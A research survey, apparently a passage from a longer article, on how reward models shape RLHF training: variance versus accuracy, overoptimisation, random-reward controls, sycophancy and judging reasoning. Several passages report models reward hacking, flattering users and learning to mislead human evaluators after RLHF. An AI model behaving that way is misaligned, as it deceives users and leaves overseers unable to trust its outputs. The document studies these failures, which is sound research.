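*MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, adds that a basic policy-gradient algorithm's expected improvement is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Developers already use this idea to choose training prompts. Some methods described in *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) drop prompts the policy nearly always passes or fails, while others sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance.

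The theorem has two other consequences. First, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow to improve true quality, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good response far above all others. Second, the best reward model depends on the policy. If the policy writes response A only once in a thousand attempts, the reward model with scores of 2.0 and 0.6 has a variance of about 0.002 instead of 0.49. It still separates A from B equally well, but the policy almost never produces an A to reward.

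### A perfectly accurate reward model that trained slowly

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. Paying people to judge every policy would have cost too much, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. "Accuracy" here means agreement with ArmoRM's rankings.

They trained five reward models on pairs from different sources. For the first, the policy itself wrote all the responses. For the others, a growing share came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses from other models. They made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. For comparison, they also trained a policy on ArmoRM directly.

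| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

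The squeezed model raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imperfect reward models even raised it faster than ArmoRM, the model used to measure true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance, −0.507 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses, and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The best predictor was the average of reward variance and accuracy, with a correlation of 0.940.

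The negative correlations are not a general law. Razin and colleagues built the squeezed model to be accurate but slow to train a policy, and they note that the relationship changes with the set of reward models. Among the five models they trained, accuracy on the policy's own responses rises with reward variance, while accuracy on UltraFeedback responses mostly falls. A benchmark built from other models' responses would have ranked the lowest-variance model first.

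Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With the imperfect reward models, true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. The more accurate ones typically reached a given true reward with less drift from the reference policy. In a second experiment with four public reward models and several policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own score the most, but true reward did not rise to match because the model was inaccurate. The best of the four reward models varied from policy to policy.

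### How well accuracy predicts the result

A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The policy does not change, and only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Several groups have compared best-of-n sampling with full training.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, randomly flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies for it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain from optimising against the proxy with the gain from optimising against the true reward.

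Accuracy had a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, of 0.753 with the outcome of best-of-n sampling and 0.610 with the outcome of PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm). But reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. The design probably makes accuracy look like a better predictor than it is, because the ten models differ mainly in how many bad labels they learned from, whereas rival reward models in practice differ in many ways.

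Wen and colleagues also looked for better predictors:

- Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.642 to between 0.658 and 0.688, depending on the metric. When they held the number of human comparisons constant, the extra responses brought PPO no significant advantage.
- For PPO, the most informative test pairs set a top response against a middling one. For best-of-n, it was a middling response against a poor one. PPO moves the policy further towards high scores, so mistakes near the top matter more.
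- Testing on responses from the policy itself did not consistently help, which fits poorly with the stress that Razin and colleagues put on such responses.
- Expected calibration error predicted almost nothing, with correlations of 0.173 for best-of-n and 0.063 for PPO.

Giving a reward model more responses to choose from makes a test stricter as well as more informative. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on varied user preferences. The highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97%, but no model picked the right response out of four more than 49.27% of the time.

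*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used nine strong reward models to train versions of the same policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model selected its top-ranked response and a lower-ranked one for every prompt. A separate copy of Llama then trained on each reward model's pairs with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which raises the probability of the top-ranked responses relative to the lower-ranked ones without sampling new responses. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies.

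The nine trained policies scored between 1172 and 1216, and the untrained one scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. Of the 12 metrics that Frick and colleagues tried, pairwise accuracy on human preference labels predicted these scores best. Rank correlations, which measure whether a reward model ranks whole language models in the same order as people do, barely predicted them. The researchers suggest that averaging over many responses discards the detail that training uses.

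They also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest subject area predicted the outcome better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.80. Scores on the original RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the outcome. All nine models scored high on it, which left little room to tell them apart.

The training method helps explain why accuracy did well here. With DPO, the reward model only sorts responses into chosen and rejected, so a narrow spread of scores does no harm. The outcome was also measured by votes from the same kind of people who had supplied the labels, which is one reason preference accuracy did better than accuracy on checked answers.

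Malik and colleagues tested how well scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, predict performance with best-of-n sampling and PPO. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 performance on tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. For PPO, they used 17 reward models to train separate copies of Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, with averages close to the 60.3 that DPO had achieved. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, so these results don't show which reward models would still have produced good policies after longer training.

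The reward model's origin mattered more than its score. When it came from a different line of models than the policy, for example from Llama Instruct instead of Tulu, the trained policy did much worse, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models. A weaker drift penalty did not close this gap. Training the reward model on different prompts from those used in PPO also hurt the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own base model with a top reward model's recipe, since downloading the finished reward model may not work. Low reward variance is one possible cause of the mismatch, but any systematic misjudgement of the policy's style would have the same effect.

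Later papers report similar results. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on Nvidia's reasoning models, the largest reward model, with 72 billion parameters, trained the best chat policy. The policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model learned to write longer responses, which raised its score. RewardBench scores tracked quality overall, but a higher score did not reliably mean a better reward model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares three reward models that did about equally well in best-of-n sampling. Under PPO, two of them soon led to reward hacking and falling quality.

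The most accurate of several reward models need not be the best one to train on. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained policies to give relevant, factual and complete answers, and moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than highly accurate ones. This pattern does not hold as a general rule. Accuracy and policy quality rose together in Wen and colleagues' experiments, and Razin and colleagues' theory gives no reason to avoid accuracy. According to the theory, at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train policies quickly and others slowly. This would explain the 2024 result if the more accurate models in that study happened to separate the policy's responses less.

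### Which mistakes matter

Accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss, Razin and others from the same group, 2026) shows that some mistakes do no harm and a few speed up learning. The argument uses the slope from the earlier proof, $\pi(y)(r(y)-\bar r)$, which depends on how common a response is as well as how good it is.

Suppose the policy solves the coat problem correctly 1% of the time, takes off the 20%, reaches £40 and stops 30% of the time, and is simply wrong the rest of the time. Suppose also that the true rewards for these outcomes are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the slope is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144 for the full solution and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the half-finished one. Training raises the logit of the half-finished answer about 26 times as fast, although the full solution has the higher reward.

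Shang and colleagues prove that this can stall training. If the best response is rare enough at the start, its probability falls until the policy gives the mediocre response almost every time, and by then the gradient has nearly vanished. A reward model that wrongly gave the half-finished answer −1 would prevent the stall, because the policy would move directly towards the full solution. The time saved can be arbitrarily large. By the same reasoning, an error in the reward model can be harmful without causing reward hacking. If a bad but common response gets a middling score, the policy can stall on that response even though the best one still scores higher.

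Two kinds of scoring mistakes are mostly harmless. A response that scores below the policy's initial average generally loses probability anyway, so its exact score rarely matters unless it is actually the best response. A response that the policy hardly ever gives has little influence on training at first, whatever its score. The proofs cover simplified policies with a single prompt and exact gradients, but small experiments with sampled gradients showed similar trends.

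The researchers used this to build a harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a misranked pair when the rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with each of 13 public reward models, again using ArmoRM as the truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were negative in some settings. Wen and colleagues found a much higher correlation of 0.610 for PPO, probably because ten noisy versions of one reward model differ in fewer ways than 13 separately developed ones. The lower figures are more relevant to a developer choosing among public reward models.

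The theory applies to verifiable rewards too. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two extra constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When the policy already met one constraint much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two constraints started out about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit succeeded, so the starting probabilities don't fully determine which reward works.

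### Overoptimisation

A reward model's mistakes become more important the harder the policy optimises against it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the typical course of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller ones on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true reward rose, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the true reward well:

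$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how much true reward the policy gains early on, and $\beta$ describes how quickly those gains shrink. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Larger reward models and more training data raised the peak.

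Distance from the starting policy also helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results. Picking the best of $n$ responses moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 responses and only 5.9 for 1,000. Reinforcement learning has no built-in limit like this, and Wen and colleagues ran PPO without a drift penalty.

Overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. In the mildest form, the regressional Goodhart effect, the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, $r = r^* + z$. Responses with very high scores then tend to have lucky noise as well as real quality. If both parts follow normal distributions with mean zero and variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$, the expected true reward of a response with score $r$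 is $s\,r$, where

$$s = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

Wen and colleagues worked out this relationship numerically, but it also has the closed form above (where $\pi$ is the number 3.14). A pairwise accuracy of 75% gives $s = 0.5$, so half of any apparent gain is real. At 90%, about nine tenths is real. If all errors were of this kind, accuracy alone would determine the extent of overoptimisation, and true reward would never fall as the score rose.

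In Wen and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, true reward hardly dropped when the model trained on unflipped labels served as the truth. When the truth was a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, true reward fell noticeably for nearly all of the other models, including some with similar accuracy. Independent noise cannot produce such a fall, which requires errors that are larger or more one-sided among the responses that optimisation favours.

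Fluri, Lang and colleagues showed how general the problem is in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They study regret, the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. For a given data distribution, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But however small the error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can have that error and still produce a policy with high regret. Adding a drift penalty does not remove the problem.

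Suppose every response to a prompt deserves a score of 0, and a reward model scores them all correctly except for one useless response, which it scores at 1. The reference policy gives that response once in 10,000 attempts, so the average error is only 0.0001, and a test set would probably miss the mistake. With a penalty strength of $\lambda = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of that response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and so gives it 69% of the time.

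This is compatible with Shang and colleagues' result that errors on rare responses are harmless, because that result holds only for a limited training time. For the result to apply, a response's probability must be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. Stopping after a few epochs, as developers commonly do, therefore protects against some errors that a drift penalty would allow.

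### Random rewards as a control

Comparing policies trained on different reward models shows which reward model did better, but not how much of the improvement came from the reward. Training can change a policy even when the reward contains no information, so researchers can repeat the run with random rewards to measure that effect.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared correct and random rewards in training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Rewarding correct answers raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. Without the random-reward comparison, one would have credited the whole 29.1-point gain to rewarding correct answers.

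The result is surprising because a coin toss favours no response over any other. Its scores differ widely within one group of samples, but each response gets the same reward on average, so the true reward variance is zero. Anyone who estimates the variance from a single set of scores can mistake noise for a useful signal.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. On this account, training amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. This Qwen model already tended to reason in code, and its answers were more often correct when it did. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of responses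 that used code rose from about 65% to over 90%.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this result to the model having seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model never did. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards brought steady improvement. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the chat format. Without that format, the untrained model scored about as well as the trained one.

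However, memorised test questions cannot fully explain these gains. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report similar gains for models from the Llama and QwQ families, and calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a meaningful signal. They propose that stronger models benefit because fewer of their responses are wrong, so a random reward reinforces fewer mistakes.

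*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu et al., 2026) tested that idea with two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2, one from the end of its general training and one from slightly later, after it had started on more specialised data. Both trained on the same responses with the same random rewards, so neither could benefit from having fewer mistakes to reinforce. With responses from the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained an average of 13.7 points across 16 runs and the earlier one gained 2.9. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. The test problems were synthetic, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the gain.

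Another experiment replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The prompt seems to bring out abilities the model already has, and random updates sometimes strengthen them. Results varied widely between runs, so the average is a much better guide to what to expect than the best run.

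*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes the cause of these gains as an open question. It notes that the original gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a more recent maths competition, and that Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse under the same random rewards. Mao and colleagues later succeeded with particular OLMo-2 checkpoints, so even two versions of one model may need separate controls.

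A random-reward run therefore has to start from the same checkpoint as the real one, use the same prompts and algorithm, and be repeated several times. It is most informative on problems newer than the model. It would help interpret the plateau that Malik and colleagues found, where many different reward models raised the same policy's score from 54.1 to around 60. If random rewards achieved much of that gain, the plateau would be weak evidence on whether accuracy matters. If they achieved none of it, moderately accurate reward models would already supply most of what PPO could use in that setting.

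## Correct about what: approval, answers or reasons?

A reward model can be correct in that it favours responses people approve of, responses with right answers, or responses with sound reasoning. The coat problem showed that these standards can conflict. Training on approval can teach a policy to make mistakes that people approve of, and training on answers can teach it bad arguments that happen to reach the right answer. Checking the reasons can catch both faults, but it takes more work and usually relies on reasons that people have written down, which may also be wrong.

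### Approval

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants and looked for a cause in the preference labels. In Anthropic's public dataset, responses that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness. Optimising against reward models trained on preferences sometimes favoured agreement over truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reviews this work and notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model flattered users so much that they could not rely on it.

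Labellers who don't want flattery can also approve a wrong answer because they can't spot the mistake. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave human evaluators a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and its computer programs. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. Evaluators' rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. A reward model trained on those verdicts could keep a high pairwise accuracy while becoming worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

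Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when optimisation increases agreement with false beliefs. Suppose the user with the coat problem adds "I think it's £50", and a share $p$ of the reference policy's responses agree. The optimal policy reweights each response in proportion to $\exp(r/\lambda)$, so the share that agree changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

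where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over the agreeing responses and $m_0$ is its average over the correcting ones. If agreeing responses score 1.0, corrections score 0.8 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, an agreement rate of 20% rises to 65%. If the two scores change places, it falls to about 3%. A policy that never agrees to begin with stays that way, because $p$ is zero.

When scores vary within each group, the highest scores can matter more than the averages. Suppose corrections all score 0.8, while agreeing responses score 0 except for one in a hundred, which scores 2. Corrections have a much higher average score, and under weak optimisation the policy becomes less sycophantic. Under stronger optimisation, with $\lambda = 0.1$, agreement rises from 20% to more than 99% because the policy concentrates on the rare agreeing responses that score 2.

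The gap in scores comes from pairs in which one response agrees and the other corrects. Each pair has a log-odds that labellers choose the agreeing response. Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley–Terry model fits the labels exactly, the reward model scores agreement higher on average if and only if the mean of these log-odds is positive. The reward model can therefore favour correction even when labellers choose agreement more often than not. For example, if they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the mean is about −0.09.

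They also tested public reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsements got the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling then made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. These reward models favoured correction on most questions, so an average over all of them would hide the large minority on which they push the policy towards sycophancy.

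Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to keep agreement at its original level. In the first coat example, the penalty would be 0.2, the gap between the two scores. To apply it, a developer must detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false, and the second requires a standard other than approval.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is not always a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish justified from unjustified agreement in three preference datasets. A language model graded whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which people preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they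 preferred the one that agreed less.

| User's claim | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena voters | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement appeared when agreement was right, so the labels give only weak support to the idea that people simply reward flattery. Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because its voters favoured validation most when the user's moral claim was invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train reward models on these labels, but they point out that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model to favour agreement in general.

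Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because that person may share the mistake. The Chatbot Arena figures fit this. But Anthropic's crowdworkers also judged replies in their own conversations, and their gap on invalid moral claims was only 3.4 points. The conjecture therefore needs a direct test.

Replacing the labellers with an AI judge does not remove the problem, because the judge's rubric can still reward responses that seek the user's approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, with no mention of sycophancy. The social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained copies of a small Llama model with a rubric that emphasised it and others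 with a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites. The rate was higher in the first group for all 20 values, and the overall gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. They had picked these values because judges using them tended to favour sycophantic responses, and randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can train sycophancy, but not how often rubrics do so in practice.

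Not all sycophancy comes from the reward. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from before, during and after post-training. When a prompt contained a wrong suggestion, even models with no post-training moved towards it, and they moved further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But these models mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained model dropped its correct answer more often than the checkpoint it started from.

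This habit already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, when models had only imitated example responses. Preference training then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family, but in the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models that reason before answering may behave differently. Still, a developer who finds a sycophantic policy can't assume that the reward model caused the sycophancy. The prompt can also contribute. Across the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, adding a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points.

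### Answers

A verifiable reward removes the incentive to flatter on questions that have an answer key. On the coat problem, an answer of £50 scores zero even if its warm explanation convinces the user or a hurried labeller. But the reward doesn't depend on how the policy reached £48. A response earns full reward here even if it claims that a 20% cut and a 20% rise always cost the seller £2, a rule that would give the wrong answer for an £80 coat.

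Outcome supervision means training on final answers, and process supervision means training on judgements of each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on school maths problems. They led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but getting the steps right required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. The paper's best methods cut the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from the previous best of 14.0% to 3.4%.

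In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 labels for individual solution steps on harder problems. They then used reward models to pick one solution from many attempts at each problem. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer on 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for a model trained on outcomes. Judging steps therefore helped even when success was measured by final answers.

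Outcome rewards can still improve reasoning indirectly. Suppose a share $v$ of the policy's responses reason validly, that valid reasoning gives a right answer with probability $a$, and that invalid reasoning does so with probability $b$. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, valid responses beat the policy's average reward by

$$a-\big[v\,a+(1-v)\,b\big]=(1-v)(a-b)$$

Training on answers alone favours valid reasoning whenever valid reasoning reaches the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes this argument for GRPO. It also reports that such training made sound reasoning more common among right answers, as judged by another language model.

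The strength of the effect depends on how easy the answer is to guess. In both examples here, $v = 0.5$. On an open maths problem, $a$ might be 0.95 and $b$ 0.02. Valid reasoning then has an advantage of 0.465, and only 2% of right answers rest on bad reasoning. A judge choosing between two responses will be right about half the time by luck, so $a$ might be 0.9 and $b$ 0.6. The advantage then falls to 0.15, and 40% of right verdicts rest on bad reasoning.

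Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a similar contrast in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. On MATH-500, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model. They were common in preference judging, where 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model. Developers who use verifiable rewards often deal with guessable questions by dropping multiple-choice items or rewriting them as open ones, but a choice between two responses cannot be rewritten as an open question.

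However, the two measurements used different standards. For maths, a language model compared each solution with a reference solution. For preference judging, it compared the judge's critique with a human one, so a judge that found a real fault the human had missed could count as flawed. This difference may explain part of the contrast, although the small number of possible verdicts is a good reason to expect a large gap anyway.

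### The reasons behind a verdict

A reward model can be accurate for the wrong reasons. *RRM* (2024) points out that if 80% of the winning responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. A generative reward model's written reasons can expose such shortcuts. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares these reasons with the ones human experts gave.

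They call their measure rationale consistency. It starts from 1,000 pairs of responses on which human annotators had written comments. GPT-5 split the comments into short, separate points and dropped vague ones such as "better overall", leaving three to seven points per pair. The judge under test then lists five reasons in order of importance and gives its verdict. Another language model scores how fully each of the judge's reasons covers each human point, from 0 to 1. Each reason can count towards only one point, so a single broad remark can't take credit for several. The measure is

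$$\mathrm{RC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|H_k|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

where $H_k$ is the set of human points for pair $k$, $s_{ij}$ is the score for human point $i$ and judge reason $j$, and $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching between the two lists.

In one case, a user wanted advertisements for "Tips" that mentioned playing in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100. The human experts preferred the second response. They noted that the first left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, and that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred the second response, but because that response stated that its ads were under 100 characters, used emoji and labelled its options clearly. None of these reasons matched the experts' four points, so o3-mini scored 0. The larger o3 also preferred the second response and matched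 three of the points, for a score of 0.75.

This case was typical of the two models. Across the benchmark they agreed with the human verdicts about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar split. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that o3-mini reached the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. They call this combination of high accuracy and low consistency "deceptive alignment", but that term usually describes a model hiding its aims to get through training, and nothing in these tests involves hidden aims.

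The measure hardly depends on which language model does the matching, since scores from two quite different models were almost identical ($R^2 = 0.983$). Model rankings also stayed similar on 207 creative-writing cases labelled by other annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85. These results show the measure is stable, but not that the human points are right or complete.

The researchers then used the same idea as a reward for training generative reward models:

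$$R = R_{\text{outcome}}\times R_{\text{rationale}},\qquad R_{\text{rationale}}=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k}P_k\,I_k$$

$R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. $I_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches a human point and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of its first $k$ reasons that match. Suppose the humans made four points, and the judge's first, second and fourth reasons match. The rationale reward is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4, or about 0.69. If the same three reasons came last in a list of five, it would be about 0.36, so the judge has to put the important points first. The two rewards are multiplied, so the product is 0 if the verdict is wrong or none of the reasons match. Both rewards are necessary. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted them.

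The control runs used the same training with $R_{\text{outcome}}$ alone. The two benchmark rows in the table are for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters.

| | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench accuracy | – | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| JudgeBench accuracy | – | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| Rationale consistency, main benchmark | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |

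Rewarding verdicts alone made the reasons worse than before any training, while the combined reward raised consistency from 25% to 37%. The improvement carried over only slightly to creative writing, where the main benefit was avoiding the decline.

The two kinds of training earned almost the same outcome reward throughout, so a developer who watched only agreement with the labels would not have seen that one judge was six points better on JudgeBench. With verdict rewards alone, the judge stopped checking evidence and used easier methods instead. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, while under the combined reward it fell to 0.05%. Careful and careless reasons must have led to right verdicts about equally often on the training pairs, so $a-b$ in the formula for outcome rewards was close to zero and the outcome reward did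 little to preserve careful reasons.

The benefit also carried over to the policies trained with these judges. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, the policy trained with the combined judge scored 69.1% and the one trained with the verdict-only judge scored 62.0%. On the general part, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Part of the advantage may come from the fact that a list of four specific faults gives a judge much more information than a single label.

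Wang, Wang and colleagues tried a less strict version of the same idea. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1 even if the reasons are poor, plus a bonus if the critique resembles the human one. The bonus improved a 7-billion-parameter judge on all seven of their benchmarks, by between 0.4 and 3.2 points. The judge's critiques used words like "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. A policy trained with this judge beat one trained with a verdict-only judge 52% of the time and lost 39% of the time, and it also wrote shorter responses.

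Human critiques are expensive, so they also trained a second reward model to predict the bonus on pairs without critiques. This worked much better when they kept updating that model during training, since a fixed version became less accurate as the judge's writing changed. Giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques did worse than giving no bonus, which they attribute to conflicting signals.

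### Judging the steps of a solution

The Qwen team's reward concerns the reasons a judge gives for its verdict. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed parts of the input to test whether reward models can recognise good reasoning in the response itself. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and estimated the probability that a maths solution is correct. They picked the best of several solutions, sometimes without seeing the question.

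With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, a single attempt scored 64.4% on average over four sets of problems. Using the smallest reward model to pick the best of 16 attempts raised the score to 66.5%. When the question was hidden from the reward model, the score was still 66.1%, so about four fifths of the gain came from reading the solutions alone. Showing the reward model the wrong question lowered the score further, to 65.4%. Changing the numbers in the question altered individual scores even more.

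Xu and colleagues conclude that these reward models score solutions on consistency rather than on whether they are causally tied to the problem. In the terms used here, the models mostly reward logical coherence. They can therefore give a high score to a response that doesn't solve the problem. For example, a flawless calculation for a £60 coat is coherent but answers a different question from the one asked.

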